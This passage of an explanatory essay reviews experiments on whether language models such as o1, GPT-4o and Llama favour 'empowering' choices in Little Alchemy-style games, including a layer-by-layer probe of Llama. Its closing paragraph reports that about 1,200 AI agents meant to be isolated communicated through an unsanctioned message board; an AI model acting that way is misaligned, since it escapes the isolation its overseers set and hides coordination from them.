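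Most of the models gave almost no weight to empowerment, but o1 gave it more than people did. Making the other models' choices more random led them to try less familiar elements but did not make them favour empowering ones more. GPT-4o averaged 43 elements when given explicit advice on strategy, but the researchers could not rule out chance as the cause of the improvement.

To explain the weaker results, Pan and colleagues examined the larger Llama model's internal activity. The signals that best predicted the model's choice were strongest in its first layer, and those that tracked how rarely it had used an element were strongest in its second. Signals that tracked empowerment did not peak until layer 72. The researchers conclude that the model decides before it has worked out which elements lead furthest. The evidence for this timing is indirect, because a signal in an early layer may help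 predict a choice that the model completes only in its last layer. Switching off the signal most closely tied to empowerment reduced the model's use of empowerment, so that signal had some influence on its choices.

These models are about two years old, and their scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would do. A model may also have learned some of the recipes from websites, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Still, o1 did favour elements that lead to more elements. Its assigned goal, like the paid players', was to have more elements, so the result does not show what it would do with a goal that a few elements could satisfy.

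### A closed rule book

Programmers wrote the rules of all these worlds before any agent entered them, so none of the experiments could produce an unlistable possibility. Even the column in which the climbing agent built its stairs has about 3 × 10²³ possible states, far too many to print, but a short program defines them all. The stairs were newly reachable in the sense used earlier. When a player of Little Alchemy first thinks of combining clay with life, the result may be newly conceived for that player, but it was already in the game.

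Sensible ideas can also fail in a game with a fixed set of recipes. On its 200th attempt, DeepSeek-R1 combined "city" with "water", reasoning that this might make a port or a harbour. The attempt failed because the game has no such recipe. A sensible combination that the game's creator did not include scores no better than a random one that fails. The score therefore measures how well players guess one person's list of recipes, although Brändle and colleagues found that players largely share the intuitions behind it.

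Outside games, designers may not know everything their agents can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board.
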